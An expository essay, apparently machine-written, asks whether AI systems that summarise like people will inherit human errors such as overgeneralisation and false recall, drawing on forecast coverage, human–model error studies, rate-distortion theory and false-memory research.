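# Whether AI that abstracts and summarises like people will reason badly in the ways people do

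## What is the claim, and what would count as inheriting a human failure?

People remember meaning better than wording. A day after a conversation, most people can give its gist, but few can repeat a sentence exactly. Psychologists call memory for the general meaning gist memory and memory for the exact words verbatim memory. Some familiar errors seem to follow from this difference. People state a conclusion more broadly than its source supports (overgeneralisation), report remarks that fit the occasion but that nobody made (false recall), or argue against a cruder version of an opponent's view (a straw man). AI systems also condense what they take in. The claim is that systems which condense as people do will make the same errors, and will make more of them as they become more capable.

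### A forecast and its summaries

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and far exceeds it by early 2028. According to the announcement, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the project's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, considered 2027 the single most likely year. His median, the date with even odds on either side, had already slipped to 2028, and other team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The post suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. It also described two possible outcomes. AI with the wrong goals could move against humans as early as 2030, or people could keep control of AI while power becomes concentrated among a few technology magnates and officials.

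Seven months later Kokotajlo remarked that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. Gary Marcus replied in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, describing the scenario as the one where AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that matches people at most mental work) arrives in 2027 and "in short order kills us all". His summary leaves out the medians and the outcome in which nobody dies. Several newspapers and magazines then ran similar headlines.

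In January 2026 the forecasters responded in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. They pointed out that some of the articles had compared the old mode with a new median, which made the change look larger than it was. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to about 2030. They also accepted some of the blame because they had not reported their old medians very prominently. Marcus had other objections that do not depend on the date. When the scenario first came out, he called it a work of fiction with thin reasoning behind it. The straw man in this episode therefore accompanied a real disagreement, as most straw men probably do.

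Refusing to summarise would not have helped. METR (2025), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, explained that titles and abstracts cannot hold every caveat, and that if researchers do not write the short version, people who know less will. METR had learned this from its own paper on the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. The result covered only software tasks that a program can score, and although the paper discussed that limit in detail, many readers still took the result to be about all tasks.

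### The argument in five steps

Written out, the claim runs as follows.

1. General intelligence needs abstraction. To deal with a new case, a mind has to treat it as an instance of something it has met before.
2. Abstraction discards detail.
3. When the missing detail matters later, the mind fills the gap with what it expects.
4. AI systems abstract in the way people do.
5. So AI systems will err in the ways people do, and more so as they come to rely more on abstraction.

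The first two steps produce a lossy summary, a shorter version from which nobody can fully recover the original. Some researchers regard the resulting errors as unavoidable. *The Price of Meaning* (2026) holds that any memory organised by meaning must produce false recall, and *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) attributes false memories to the same thing that makes generalisation possible.

Each step can still fail. It is hard to deny that intelligence needs some abstraction, but how much it needs depends on which resources are limited. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) attributed several features of human thinking, including rapid learning and breaking problems into parts, to limits on time, computation and communication. Machines have different limits, and may have less need to save resources by abstracting.

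Abstraction also does not have to destroy detail. A library keeps its books after cataloguing them, and a computer can store a summary with the full text and go back to the text when the wording matters. The detail is then lost only if the system fails to check. Nor does a system have to fill in what a summary leaves out. A careful reader of a headline can note that it gives no probability and stop there, and a machine could in principle do the same.

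Judging whether AI systems abstract as people do is harder and requires some knowledge of language models, the programs behind today's chatbots. Developers train such a model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of human-written text. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and the weights then stay fixed while people use it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes the trained model as a compressor that can generate text, although it sometimes reproduces passages word for word. In later training, people rate the model's answers and developers adjust the weights to make well-rated answers more likely. The model can therefore pick up human habits from both the text and the raters' preferences.

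While answering, a model can also consult the exact wording of text in its context window, which has limited room and holds the user's question and any documents supplied with it. Reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before they answer, put those steps in the window too. A language model thus has something like a gist memory in its weights and something like a verbatim memory in its window, and an argument about one may not apply to the other.

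*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared human and machine abstraction using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text inside a model, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together. Shani and colleagues took 1,049 items that psychologists had sorted into 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, and grouped them by their embeddings in more than 40 models. The groups matched the human categories fairly well, scoring about 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the embeddings barely reflected how typical people consider each item to be of its category. People regard a robin as a more typical bird than a bat, for example, and for most models the correlation with such judgements was below 0.2. Shani and colleagues concluded that models compress information more than people do and lose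 nuance that people keep.

This result counts against the claim if the claim needs machines to abstract exactly as people do. But a system that discards more than people do has more gaps to fill, and could show the human failing in a worse form. The test also concerned words, in models whose internals are open to inspection, so it is weak evidence about what the strongest commercial models do with a long document.

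The conclusion is also weak because it concerns systems that rely more on abstraction, whereas the popular version concerns more capable systems, and these may not be the same. A stronger model might abstract more, but it might equally well keep more of the source in its context window or check its answer against the source.

### Four things that "inherit" can mean

Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* suggested that chatbots "may inherit" a tendency from people. "Inherit" has at least four possible meanings here. Suppose two students sit the same hundred-question exam. They may have a similar *error rate*, such as thirty wrong answers each. Their errors may run in the same *direction*, so that each guesses too high whenever they get a quantity wrong. They may have a similar *error composition*, with misreadings, arithmetic slips and gaps in knowledge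 making up the same shares of each student's mistakes. Or their errors may have the same *cause*, such as a faulty textbook that both used.

None of these guarantees the others. Students with equal marks can make entirely different kinds of mistakes. Two students can both overestimate everything, one because they are optimistic and the other because they misread the units. Of two students who used the same bad textbook, one may still score far higher by checking the answers.

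One set of experiments can distinguish the meanings. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. To interpret a wrong answer, they started with a short program that solves the puzzle and had a language model propose small edits to it. They kept only the edited programs that produced exactly that wrong answer. Each program they kept is a guess at the rule behind the mistake.

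People were right on 59.9% of first attempts, while two reasoning models ranged from 25.0% to 80.6%, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. Despite these differences, people and models both oversimplified. For people and for every model setting, the programs behind wrong answers were shorter than the correct ones, even after a correction for the method's own tendency to shorten programs. The most common mistake in both groups was to tie the rule to the wrong feature, for instance by recolouring the rightmost shape instead of the rarest one, but its share of a model's errors ranged from 43% to 64% and was higher in the more accurate settings. The oversimplifying looks like satisficing, which means settling for a rule that is good enough, but LeGris and colleagues allowed that people and models may search for rules in different ways. Their method also reproduced only about half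 of the human errors and between 51% and 63% of the models', and it would miss strange mistakes that are far from any version of the right rule.

Researchers often measure whether two systems fail on the same questions, which falls between these meanings. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced the term error consistency for agreement of this kind beyond what chance would produce. A model can be highly accurate and still have low error consistency with people. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, had 45 vision models identify objects from filled silhouettes and compared them with ten human observers. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those agreed with people about which silhouettes were hard as closely as people agree with one another. Two systems can also fail on the same question in different ways. *Simulating Human Memory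 with Language Models* (2026) reports that models and people who miss the same memory trial often give different kinds of wrong answer.

Causes are harder still to establish. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) tested people and models on computer code deliberately made hard to read. The reasoning models tended to fail where people failed, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.47. But extra load on memory made almost no difference to the models, which struggled instead to follow the program's logic. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi concludes more broadly that models often match human answers "for reasons that bear no resemblance to human reasoning". Part of his evidence is that models rated news sources much as people did, but their justifications reflected patterns in language, while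 people appealed to facts and experience. This is suggestive, but a justification is a doubtful guide to how a person or a model reached a judgement.

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, came closer to testing cause. They gave people and 46 models small everyday problems. For example, if soup is on the table and somebody turns on the stove, does the soup get warmer or colder? People and models both often answered wrongly, and on similar problems. The researchers then disturbed different groups of units inside the models. The human-like answers depended mostly on units that responded to particular content, such as soup and stoves, and much less on units that tracked the abstract structure of the problem. If that holds generally, it is a problem for the five-step argument, because the resemblance would be real but abstraction would not be its source. The researchers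 could not run the same experiment on human brains, so the human half of the comparison remains an inference.

Language models can make some errors without learning them from people. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a mathematical argument that the usual training objectives would lead models to produce falsehoods even if every sentence in the training text were true. A chatbot's plausible invention may therefore resemble a person's false memory without being inherited from people.

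### Free of human bias, or wrong in ways of its own

Before language models existed, many people hoped that machines would escape human failings. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, listed "human handicaps" among the reasons a digital mind might outdo people, and wrote that an artificial general intelligence "might never have the biases in the first place". In one of his examples, people asked how much a company will have grown in five years tend to answer an easier question, how fast it has grown so far, and treat the result as a forecast. Sotala thought that a digital mind might be able to rewrite such shortcuts, or outgrow them as its computing power increased. He cited evidence that people of higher general intelligence are less prone to overconfidence and hindsight bias, which suggests that limited computation causes some of these biases.

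The machines he had in mind might have had little or no resemblance to the human psyche. Now that models are trained on human text, there is much less reason to hope for that. The point about computation has held up better. In the grid puzzles, the programs behind one model's errors were 29.3% shorter than the comparison programs when the model reasoned little, and 18.6% shorter when it reasoned a lot. The model oversimplified less when it reasoned more. If thinking harder meant relying more on abstraction, the last step of the argument would predict the opposite.

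Schneier and Sanders (2025) expected something different in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*. They argued that human errors cluster, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and will often admit to not knowing calculus. A language model might be as likely to fail at calculus as to propose that cabbages eat goats, with equal confidence in both cases. Schneier and Sanders also noted exceptions, since models, like survey respondents, change their answers when the wording of a question changes, and like people they can lose track of the middle of a long document.

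Their view that the errors fall more or less at random has not held up well. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested models on 160 problems about finding the most likely explanation, and found that the models' accuracy on each problem correlated with people's at 0.67. The grid puzzles give them more support, because people's success on each puzzle correlated with the models' at only 0.30 to 0.34. But the model settings agreed with one another at 0.49 to 0.82, so the models' errors were not random, though they need not be the same errors people make.

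Schneier and Sanders cared whether AI makes human-like mistakes because institutions already have defences against such mistakes, such as copyediting and double-entry bookkeeping, and these should also work on machines that make them. The defences work less well when the person checking is prone to the same error. On the explanation problems that at least three quarters of the models got wrong, people were right 48.7% of the time, about as often as a coin toss.

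## Why does summarising lead to errors in a particular direction?

*Optimal forgetting*, which treats memory as a form of compression, points out that the distortions in what people recall are structured. For instance, people who retell a folk tale from an unfamiliar culture change it to fit their own. Losing detail at random would make memories vaguer without shifting them in any particular direction. Part of the explanation for the shift is mathematical and does not depend on how brains work. When space is short, the most accurate summary is usually a biased one.

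### The least error that a few bits allow

Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded, is the mathematics of lossy summaries. It starts with a source, meaning the items that need summarising and how often each kind occurs. The rate is the number of bits available for each item, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A distortion measure then puts a cost on every possible mistake. From these the theory works out the lowest average cost that any method of storing and recovering the items could achieve. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (2022) writes it, in slightly different notation, as

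D(R) = the minimum of E[d(X, Z)], subject to I(X; Z) ≤ R.

Here X is the original, Z is the reconstruction, d is the penalty for the difference between them, and E denotes the average. The mutual information, I(X; Z), is the number of bits the reconstruction carries about the original.

Suppose the items are fish of one species whose lengths follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 100 millimetres and a variance of 100. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so a typical fish is roughly 10 millimetres longer or shorter than average. The penalty for misreporting a length is the square of the error, so an error of 2 millimetres has a penalty of 4 and an error of 10 millimetres has a penalty of 100. One of the fish is 120 millimetres long.

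With no bits at all, the best policy is to report 100 for every fish, which costs 100 on average. With one bit, the obvious plan is to record whether each fish is longer or shorter than the mean. The best guess for a fish marked "longer" is then about 108, the average length of the longer half. The 120-millimetre fish comes back as 108, and the average cost over all the fish falls to about 36. A code that handles many fish together can do better, but only up to a limit. For a normal distribution and squared error, the limit is

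D = variance × 2^(−2R).

Each extra bit therefore divides the lowest possible average squared error, D, by four. A code that reaches this limit also shrinks each item's distance from the mean, keeping on average a fraction 1 − D/variance of it. With one bit the fraction is 0.75, so the 120-millimetre fish is reconstructed as 100 + 0.75 × 20 = 115 millimetres on average.

| Bits per fish | Lowest average cost | Average report for the 120 mm fish | Pull towards the mean |
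|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 1 | 25 | 115 | 5 |
| 2 | 6.25 | 118.75 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.56 | 119.69 | 0.31 |

The best possible code systematically underestimates the length of long fish. Stretching every report away from 100 would remove this bias, so that the 120-millimetre fish came back at 120 on average. But it would also magnify the random scatter in the reports, and in the one-bit case the average squared error would rise from 25 to 33.3. Most fish are close to 100, so a report far from 100 is more likely to be partly due to scatter, and moving it back towards 100 reduces the average error.

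The biased code is more accurate for some fish and less accurate for others. For a fish of exactly average length, its expected squared error is 18.75, compared with 33.3 for the stretched code. For the 120-millimetre fish, its expected squared error is 43.75, compared with 33.3. So a summary can be as accurate as possible overall and still be least reliable about unusual cases, which are often the ones the reader most needs to know about.

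The table also bears on the claim that more capable systems will make more of these errors. The pull would shrink if greater capability only meant more room for each item, but that room also depends on how many items share the total. *Efficient Data Compression in Perception and Perceptual Memory* (Bates and Jacobs, 2020) uses this to explain why people remember each object on a screen less well when there are more objects. A system with ten bits for five fish has two bits for each, and its lowest average error is 6.25. With twice the bits and four times the fish, it has one bit for each, and the error goes back up to 25. A stronger model could likewise have less room for each item if it takes on much longer documents.

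Bates and Jacobs calculated the best reconstructions of items that fall into two groups. At high capacity the reconstructions were close to the true value, but at low capacity they were close to the centre of the nearer group. This is roughly what happens when somebody mistakes a new idea for the most similar one they already know. Heavy compression can also replace missing detail with false detail. *A compressed code for memory discrimination* gives the example of a new yellow and green box of crayons. A mildly compressed memory loses the colour of the crayons, while a very heavily compressed one turns the box into a crumpled yellow and red bag.

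### Human memory as a weighted average

Psychologists arrived at much the same formula by studying people. In 1991 Huttenlocher, Hedges and Duncan had people report the position of a dot in a circle. People spontaneously divided the circle into quarters and misplaced the dots towards a central point in each quarter. The researchers' explanation, now known as the category-adjustment model, is that memory keeps both an inexact trace of the dot's position and the category it fell into. People combine the two when they have to give an exact answer. They also rule out positions beyond the category's boundary, which pushes some reports inwards. The trace itself may be unbiased, and the bias may enter only when people make the estimate. As in the fish example, Huttenlocher and colleagues argued that the bias may improve accuracy overall because it makes reports less variable.

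In the version that Xu, Hemmer and Zhang (2024), in *Towards a Generalized Bayesian Model of Reconstructive Memory*, set out, the estimate is

w × category mean + (1 − w) × trace,

where w is the variance of the memory noise divided by the sum of that variance and the category's own variance. If the noise has a variance of 33.3 and the category is the fish above, w is 0.25. A trace of 120 becomes an estimate of 115, and the average cost falls from 33.3 to 25. These are the numbers for the one-bit code.

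Noise limits memory in the category-adjustment model, while capacity limits it in rate-distortion theory. The noise stays the same whatever the items are, but the capacity has to cover their whole range. If the variance of the fish rises to 400, the average squared error after adjustment rises from 25 to only about 31 with the noise fixed at 33.3, but to 100 with the capacity fixed at one bit. Bates and Jacobs report that people's performance follows the fixed-capacity pattern, at least qualitatively.

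Both theories predict more bias when memory is poorer. *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference* provides some direct evidence for this, reporting that people matching a colour were more biased after a delay than when they could still see it. Storing the full text could reduce a machine's bias in roughly the same way.

The simple formula fits very unusual items poorly, because it predicts that the pull keeps growing with distance from the category's centre. In one experiment that Xu and colleagues discuss, people learned where pictures appeared on a screen, and the locations they remembered shifted towards the category's centre more for typical members than for atypical ones. A walker might remember a cardinal as closer to the other songbirds than it was, but remember correctly where the penguin stood.

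Xu and colleagues explain this by supposing that people also judge whether an item belongs to the category at all. Their model adds a second, very broad category for items that don't fit, and weights the two categories by how probable each is. For illustration, suppose the second category has the same mean as the fish and a variance of 10,000, and both categories are equally likely beforehand. A trace of 120 then moves towards the mean by about 3.3 millimetres and a trace of 140 by only about 0.4, compared with 5 and 10 under the simple formula. If summaries of ideas work like this, they are most likely to lose the qualifications that make a case slightly unusual, because a bizarre case is easily recognised as not belonging to the category.

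Researchers also dispute whether people use the category mean at all. Duffy and Smith (2017), in *On the Category Adjustment Model*, repeated an experiment from 2000 that had supported the model. Forty-one people each reproduced the lengths of 192 lines from memory, one at a time. The earlier researchers had averaged their data over many trials, but Duffy and Smith analysed 7,751 single judgements. They found that people's answers leaned towards the last few lines and not towards the mean of all the lines so far, and they found no sign that people had learned the distribution and used it. Recent lines are a rough sample of all the lines, so the two explanations look alike once the data are averaged. *Central tendency biases must be accounted for* describes the debate as ongoing. The pull itself is not in doubt, but if Duffy and Smith are right, its cause in these experiments is closer to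 interference from recent memories than to use of statistics about all the lines, and a machine could show the same pull for a quite different reason.

### When is a bias a good use of limited resources?

The idea that a bias can be part of the best available strategy goes well beyond memory for lengths. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turned it into a general method for studying the mind. The researcher states the problem that a mental process solves, then makes assumptions about which operations the mind can carry out and what they cost in time and effort. The next step is to find the strategy with the largest value of

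expected benefit of the result − expected cost of reaching it.

The researcher compares this strategy with what people do, revises the assumptions where the two disagree, and repeats the process or stops.

Anchoring is one example. People who estimate a number often start from a first guess and adjust it too little. If each adjustment takes time and improves the answer less than the one before, stopping early can be the best policy, even though it leaves the final answer biased towards the first guess. This kind of analysis can also measure how far people fall short of the best strategy. In one set of planning problems, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time, although they matched the best strategy only about 55% of the time.

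The method's flexibility is also its weakness, because if a researcher can keep adding limits until the best strategy matches what people do, almost any bias will come out as rational. Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs made this objection in a commentary published with the article. They warned of "just-so" theorising because the proposed limits change from one field to the next, such as time in decisions and the number of variables in reasoning. They proposed using a single limit everywhere, the information capacity of rate-distortion theory.

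In another, harsher commentary, Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus argued that a brain's architecture constrains everything it does, so the claim that it does its best within its limits is empty when taken to the extreme. They also doubted that ordinary memory is close to its best. Parachutists have forgotten to pull their ripcords, and people who learn memory techniques can far exceed their usual performance with the same brain.

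A case from vision supports the objection. People see an almost vertical line as further from vertical than it is. Vertical lines are common, so a pull towards the typical case would make the line look closer to vertical. According to Lieder and Griffiths, other researchers have shown that the best allocation of limited resources among different angles predicts the observed bias. Limited resources can therefore explain both a pull towards what is common and a push away from it. The derivation may well be correct, but knowing only that a system has limited capacity would not be enough to predict the direction of its errors.

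Lieder and Griffiths anticipated part of this. They recommended measuring the limits independently, which they conceded is difficult, and judging a model by whether it predicts findings it was not designed to fit. Dobromir Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, also complained that a tool for researchers sometimes turns into a claim that people really are resource-rational. In their reply to the commentators, *Advancing rational analysis to the algorithmic level*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) said they were offering an advance in method.

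The objection applies less to the category-adjustment model than to most explanations of this kind. Once a researcher has measured the memory noise and the spread of the category, the formula determines both the direction and the size of the bias, so the penguin and the recent lines count as evidence against the model's simple form. Critics distrust repairs like the second category that Xu and colleagues added, but the repaired model also accounts for how people remember the sizes of familiar and unfamiliar objects, which previously needed a more complicated model.

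### Two good summaries can lose different things

Everything in the fish example depends on using squared error to measure distortion. *Semantic Compression of Episodic Memories* (2018) notes that rate-distortion theory leaves the distortion measure unspecified, so whoever applies the theory has to say which mistakes matter.

Suppose each item is now a drug trial with two unrelated features, the size of the drug's effect and the average age of the patients. Both are measured on scales with a variance of 100, and the system has two bits per trial. A system that gives equal weight to errors in the two features uses one bit for each, and the average squared error is 25 for each. A system that gives errors about the effect at least sixteen times as much weight uses both bits for the effect. Its average squared error falls to 6.25 for the effect but rises to 100 for age, because it reports every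 trial as having patients of average age. Both systems have the same capacity and use it optimally given how they weight errors, but the second overgeneralises, presenting a result about 80-year-olds as a result about typical patients.

People reallocate their memory in a similar way. Bates, Lerch and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive allocation of human visual working memory capacity*, studied memory for drawings of plants whose leaves varied in width and angle. In one experiment, people first learned to sort the plants by one of these features. In a later memory test, their errors shrank for the feature they had used to sort the plants and grew for the other.

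Penalties for errors can change their direction as well as their size. In a 1978 experiment, people judged the loudness of tones and lost more points for overestimating than for underestimating. They overestimated less often and underestimated more often than people whose penalties were equal. Sims analysed these results in *Efficient coding explains the universal law of generalization in human perception* and found that people had adapted efficiently to the unequal penalties. A summariser penalised more for seeming evasive than for overstating a result would have a reason to err towards overstatement.

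Even what counts as typical depends on the measure. When someone must give a single number for an uncertain quantity, the mean minimises squared error, the median minimises the average size of the error, and the most likely value gives the best chance of being exactly right. Two people could therefore have honestly summarised Kokotajlo's original forecast with dates a year apart, one giving his most likely date and the other his median.

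Rate-distortion theory applies to both machines and people, but it does not imply that they will make the same errors. A language model's training penalises wrong predictions of the next word and, later, answers that raters dislike. Human memory developed under other pressures, such as the danger of mistaking a poisonous plant for an edible one. If people and models weigh mistakes differently, one might expect the loss of typicality that Shani and colleagues found in embeddings. In vision, *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) likewise reports that people and machines have different biases.

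In the fish example, the system also always had to name a length, just as people in the dot experiments had to choose a point. If the distortion measure penalised a blank less than a bad guess, the best system would sometimes leave a blank, and a reader would at least know that something was missing.

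## What goes wrong when people keep the gist, and does it grow with ability?

People who retell a half-remembered story usually fill the gaps with something that makes sense. The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett made this famous in 1932. His Cambridge students read "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American tale that was strange to them in style and plot, and retold it from memory several times. The story became shorter and lost its style, its details soon became stock ones, and its events came to resemble what the students already knew (Mercier and Kalampalikis, 2019, *Repeated reproduction*). For example, canoes became rowing boats, and a dying man with something black coming out of his mouth became a man foaming at the mouth (Schwartz, *Remembering Bartlett*).

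For a long time the evidence for this was thin. Bartlett published sample retellings but no totals, and *Creating False Memories* (Roediger and McDermott, 1995) reported that nobody had since managed to repeat his result. When the tests followed one another quickly, people's recall of the story even improved. Bergman and Roediger (1999) were the first to repeat Bartlett's result, in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?* They tested people after 15 minutes and after a week, then retested those they could find after six months. As time passed, people forgot more of the story and distorted a larger share of what they did report. After long delays, they also added statements that were not in the story.

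Much of a story also survives retelling. A university web page, *War of the Ghosts*, reproduces a short version that one of Bartlett's readers gave after 20 hours. In it, a young man refuses to join the party "on the ground of family ties", which sounds more like Cambridge English than a folk tale. But the version keeps the canoes and the black thing that comes from the dying man's mouth. *Misremembering Bartlett* (2002) argues that neither Bartlett's experiments nor his theory shows remembering to be inherently unreliable, although he sometimes wrote as if they did. Knowing how stories usually go can distort an odd story, but it helps people remember an ordinary one. Bartlett also concluded that people pass on tales more accurately than other material, which Mercier and Kalampalikis attribute to this knowledge.

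It also matters whether the person retelling a story ever had the original. Bartlett sometimes had one person retell a story repeatedly and sometimes passed it along a chain of people. *Bartlett revisited* compared these procedures using lists of words. Correct recall held steady when the same person recalled a list repeatedly, but fell markedly along a chain, where everyone after the first person had only the previous person's version.

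People forget the exact wording of a text much faster than its content. In *Recognition memory for syntactic and semantic aspects of connected discourse* (Sachs, 1967), people listened to a story containing the sentence "He sent a letter about it to Galileo, the great Italian scientist." They then had to decide whether they had heard that sentence or one beginning "A letter about it was sent to Galileo". Immediately afterwards, they could tell the two apart about 90% of the time. After another 80 syllables, well under a minute of speech, they did little better than chance. Later experiments confirmed that wording is lost faster than content. In this case the loss did no harm, because both sentences mean the same thing.

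### Remembering a word that nobody said

In the word-list test, the loss does do harm. James Deese devised the lists in 1959, and Roediger and McDermott revived them, so the procedure is also called the Deese-Roediger-McDermott or DRM test. Each list consists of words that people commonly think of when they hear another word, the critical lure, which is left off the list. The list for "sleep", for instance, begins bed, rest, awake, tired, dream.

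In Roediger and McDermott's first experiment, 36 students heard six lists of 12 words. After each list they wrote down the words they remembered, with instructions not to guess. They recalled 65% of the words, but on 40% of the lists they also wrote down the lure, which they had not heard. Other wrong words turned up on only 14% of the lists, so the students were not guessing wildly. They then rated how sure they were that each word in a printed set had been on a list.

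| Kind of word | Recognised as on a list | Sure it was | Sure it was not |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a list | 86% | 75% | 5% |
| Critical lure | 84% | 58% | 8% |
| Weakly related to a list | 21% | near 0% | 44% |
| Unrelated | 2% | near 0% | 80% |

Students who had heard the list for "chair" were much less likely to accept "couch" or "floor" than "chair" itself. The errors therefore run towards the centre of the material, as they did with the fish and the dots. Roediger and McDermott mention an earlier experiment that is even more like those cases. People saw distorted versions of a pattern of dots and later recognised the undistorted pattern, which they had never seen. Over a week they also forgot that pattern more slowly than the ones they had seen.

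The second experiment used 30 new students and lists of 15 words. False recall rose to 55%, while the students recalled 47% of the words that really had been in the middle of the lists. This time they also had to say whether they remembered hearing a word, perhaps recalling something about the speaker's voice or the word before it, or just knew it had been on the list. On lists they had already tried to recall, they accepted 81% of the lures and claimed to remember hearing 72% of those. The share was also 72% for words they had heard, so a vivid memory didn't show whether a word had been on the list.

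Recalling a list also strengthened the false memories. Without an earlier recall test, students accepted 72% of the lures and claimed to remember 53% of those. Someone who has once reported something that did not happen may well be surer of it the next time.

These rates do not measure how often everyday memory goes wrong, because the researchers chose the lists for being misleading. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott's *Norms for word lists that create false memories* reports large differences even among lists designed to mislead. One of Deese's lists, built around "butterfly", produced no false recalls.

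### Themes or associations?

The two main explanations of the false memories differ on whether abstraction has much to do with them. According to fuzzy-trace theory, which the psychologists Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna developed, it does. Abadie and Rousselle (2023) explain in *Short-Term Phantom Recollection in 8–10-Year-Olds and Young Adults* that a person who hears "note, sound, piano, sing" stores two records in parallel: a verbatim trace of the individual words and details of how they sounded, and a gist trace of what the words have in common, which is music. The verbatim trace then fades faster.

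Suppose somebody now asks whether "music" was on the list. A person who can still retrieve the verbatim trace may notice that it contains "note" and "sound" but not "music", and answer no. A person who can't retrieve it must rely on the gist, and may wrongly answer yes because "music" fits the gist perfectly. Relying on the gist usually works well, and it would have given the right answer for "piano" and "carrot". The gist usually produces only a vague feeling of familiarity. But when many words share one theme and the test word captures that theme unusually well, people can have a detailed memory of hearing a word that nobody said, which the theory calls phantom recollection.

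On this account, people form the gist alongside the detail and lose the detail separately, so abstraction need not destroy detail in people, just as it need not in a library. A person with a firm grasp of the gist and a lasting verbatim memory should make few of these errors.

Associative-activation theory explains the same errors using only a network of associations, without a summary. Otgaar, Howe and colleagues (2016) compare the two theories in *The Malleability of Developmental Trends in Neutral and Negative Memory Illusions*. In associative-activation theory, hearing "bed", "rest" or "tired" partly activates related words in memory, including "sleep". After a dozen such words, "sleep" may be as active as the words the person heard, and the person then mistakes this activation for a memory of hearing the word.

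Deese's figures support the association explanation. Across lists, the rate of false recall correlated at 0.87 with how often the list's words made other people think of the lure. The "butterfly" list failed because its words did not make people think of butterflies, even though "butterfly" made them think of the words. A common theme is evidently not enough to produce false recall, though a defender of fuzzy-trace theory could reply that this list's theme was weak.

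A better test is how memory changes over time. If false memories rest on gist, people should forget the lures more slowly than the words they heard, whereas associative-activation theory generally gives no reason to expect a difference. *The Trajectory of Targets and Critical Lures in the Deese/Roediger–McDermott Paradigm* (Coburn, Dogra and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 40 articles and found that memory for the real words declined fairly consistently, while false memory for the lures was more persistent but more erratic. In one experiment, recall of real words fell over three weeks while recall of lures held steady. In another, it was recall of lures that declined between two weeks and two months, although people still recalled more lures than real words at the end.

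False memories can also appear after three or four seconds, with lists of only four words. Verbatim traces should still be fresh by then, and Coburn and colleagues think associative activation explains these errors better. *Creating False Memories of Words With or Without Recognition of List Items* found false recognition even when each word was on the screen for 20 milliseconds, which is hardly long enough to think about what the words have in common. Coburn and colleagues judged that the findings at longer delays fit both theories, since repeated activation might also make memory of a lure unusually durable.

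Researchers have since given the same lists to some machines. The dispute matters for machines because, if associations are enough to cause these errors, a machine could make them without abstracting anything.

### Errors that grow with understanding

Both theories make the counterintuitive prediction that young children should have fewer false memories of this kind than adults. Fuzzy-trace theory predicts this because young children are worse at extracting the gist, and associative-activation theory because they have fewer associations and activation spreads less automatically. Many experiments have confirmed the prediction, and psychologists call the pattern a developmental reversal.

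Abadie and Rousselle gave young adults and children aged eight to ten lists of eight related words, and tested them a few seconds after each list. The children wrongly accepted 42% of the related words that had not been on the list, and the adults 47%. That gap is small, but the errors seem to have arisen differently. The researchers estimated from the pattern of answers that phantom recollection accounted for half of the adults' false memories but only 16% of the children's. The two groups were equally good at recognising the real words, so the adults did not simply have worse memories.

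Reversals also occur outside word lists. *Normative developmental vs. reverse developmental trends in memory distortion* (Rosendaul, Su and Ceci, 2023) describes an experiment in which children aged four and nine heard about a class trip to a zoo. When only the older children could group the animals, for instance as predators, they were more likely to report predators that had not been in the story. The younger children could not make this mistake because they lacked the category.

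The same knowledge also improves memory when things go as expected. When asked about a medical appointment, six-year-olds were more likely than four-year-olds to report correctly that the doctor had listened to their heart. They know what doctors usually do. If the doctor doesn't listen to a child's heart, that knowledge can lead the child to report that it happened anyway.

Otgaar and colleagues reversed the usual age trend in misinformation experiments. In a typical experiment, people see an event, then hear something false about it, and later often remember the false detail. Most of the 29 papers they found that compared age groups in this way reported that younger children were the easiest to mislead. They suspected this was because the false details usually had little to do with the meaning of the event. So they filmed a robbery with many details that people associate with a pistol,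 such as a culprit in a black jacket and a hat, but no pistol. They then gave viewers false information about the missing items. In the first experiment, with 85 people, adults and children aged 11 and 12 accepted more of it than children aged six and seven. Three further experiments also found that susceptibility rose with age.

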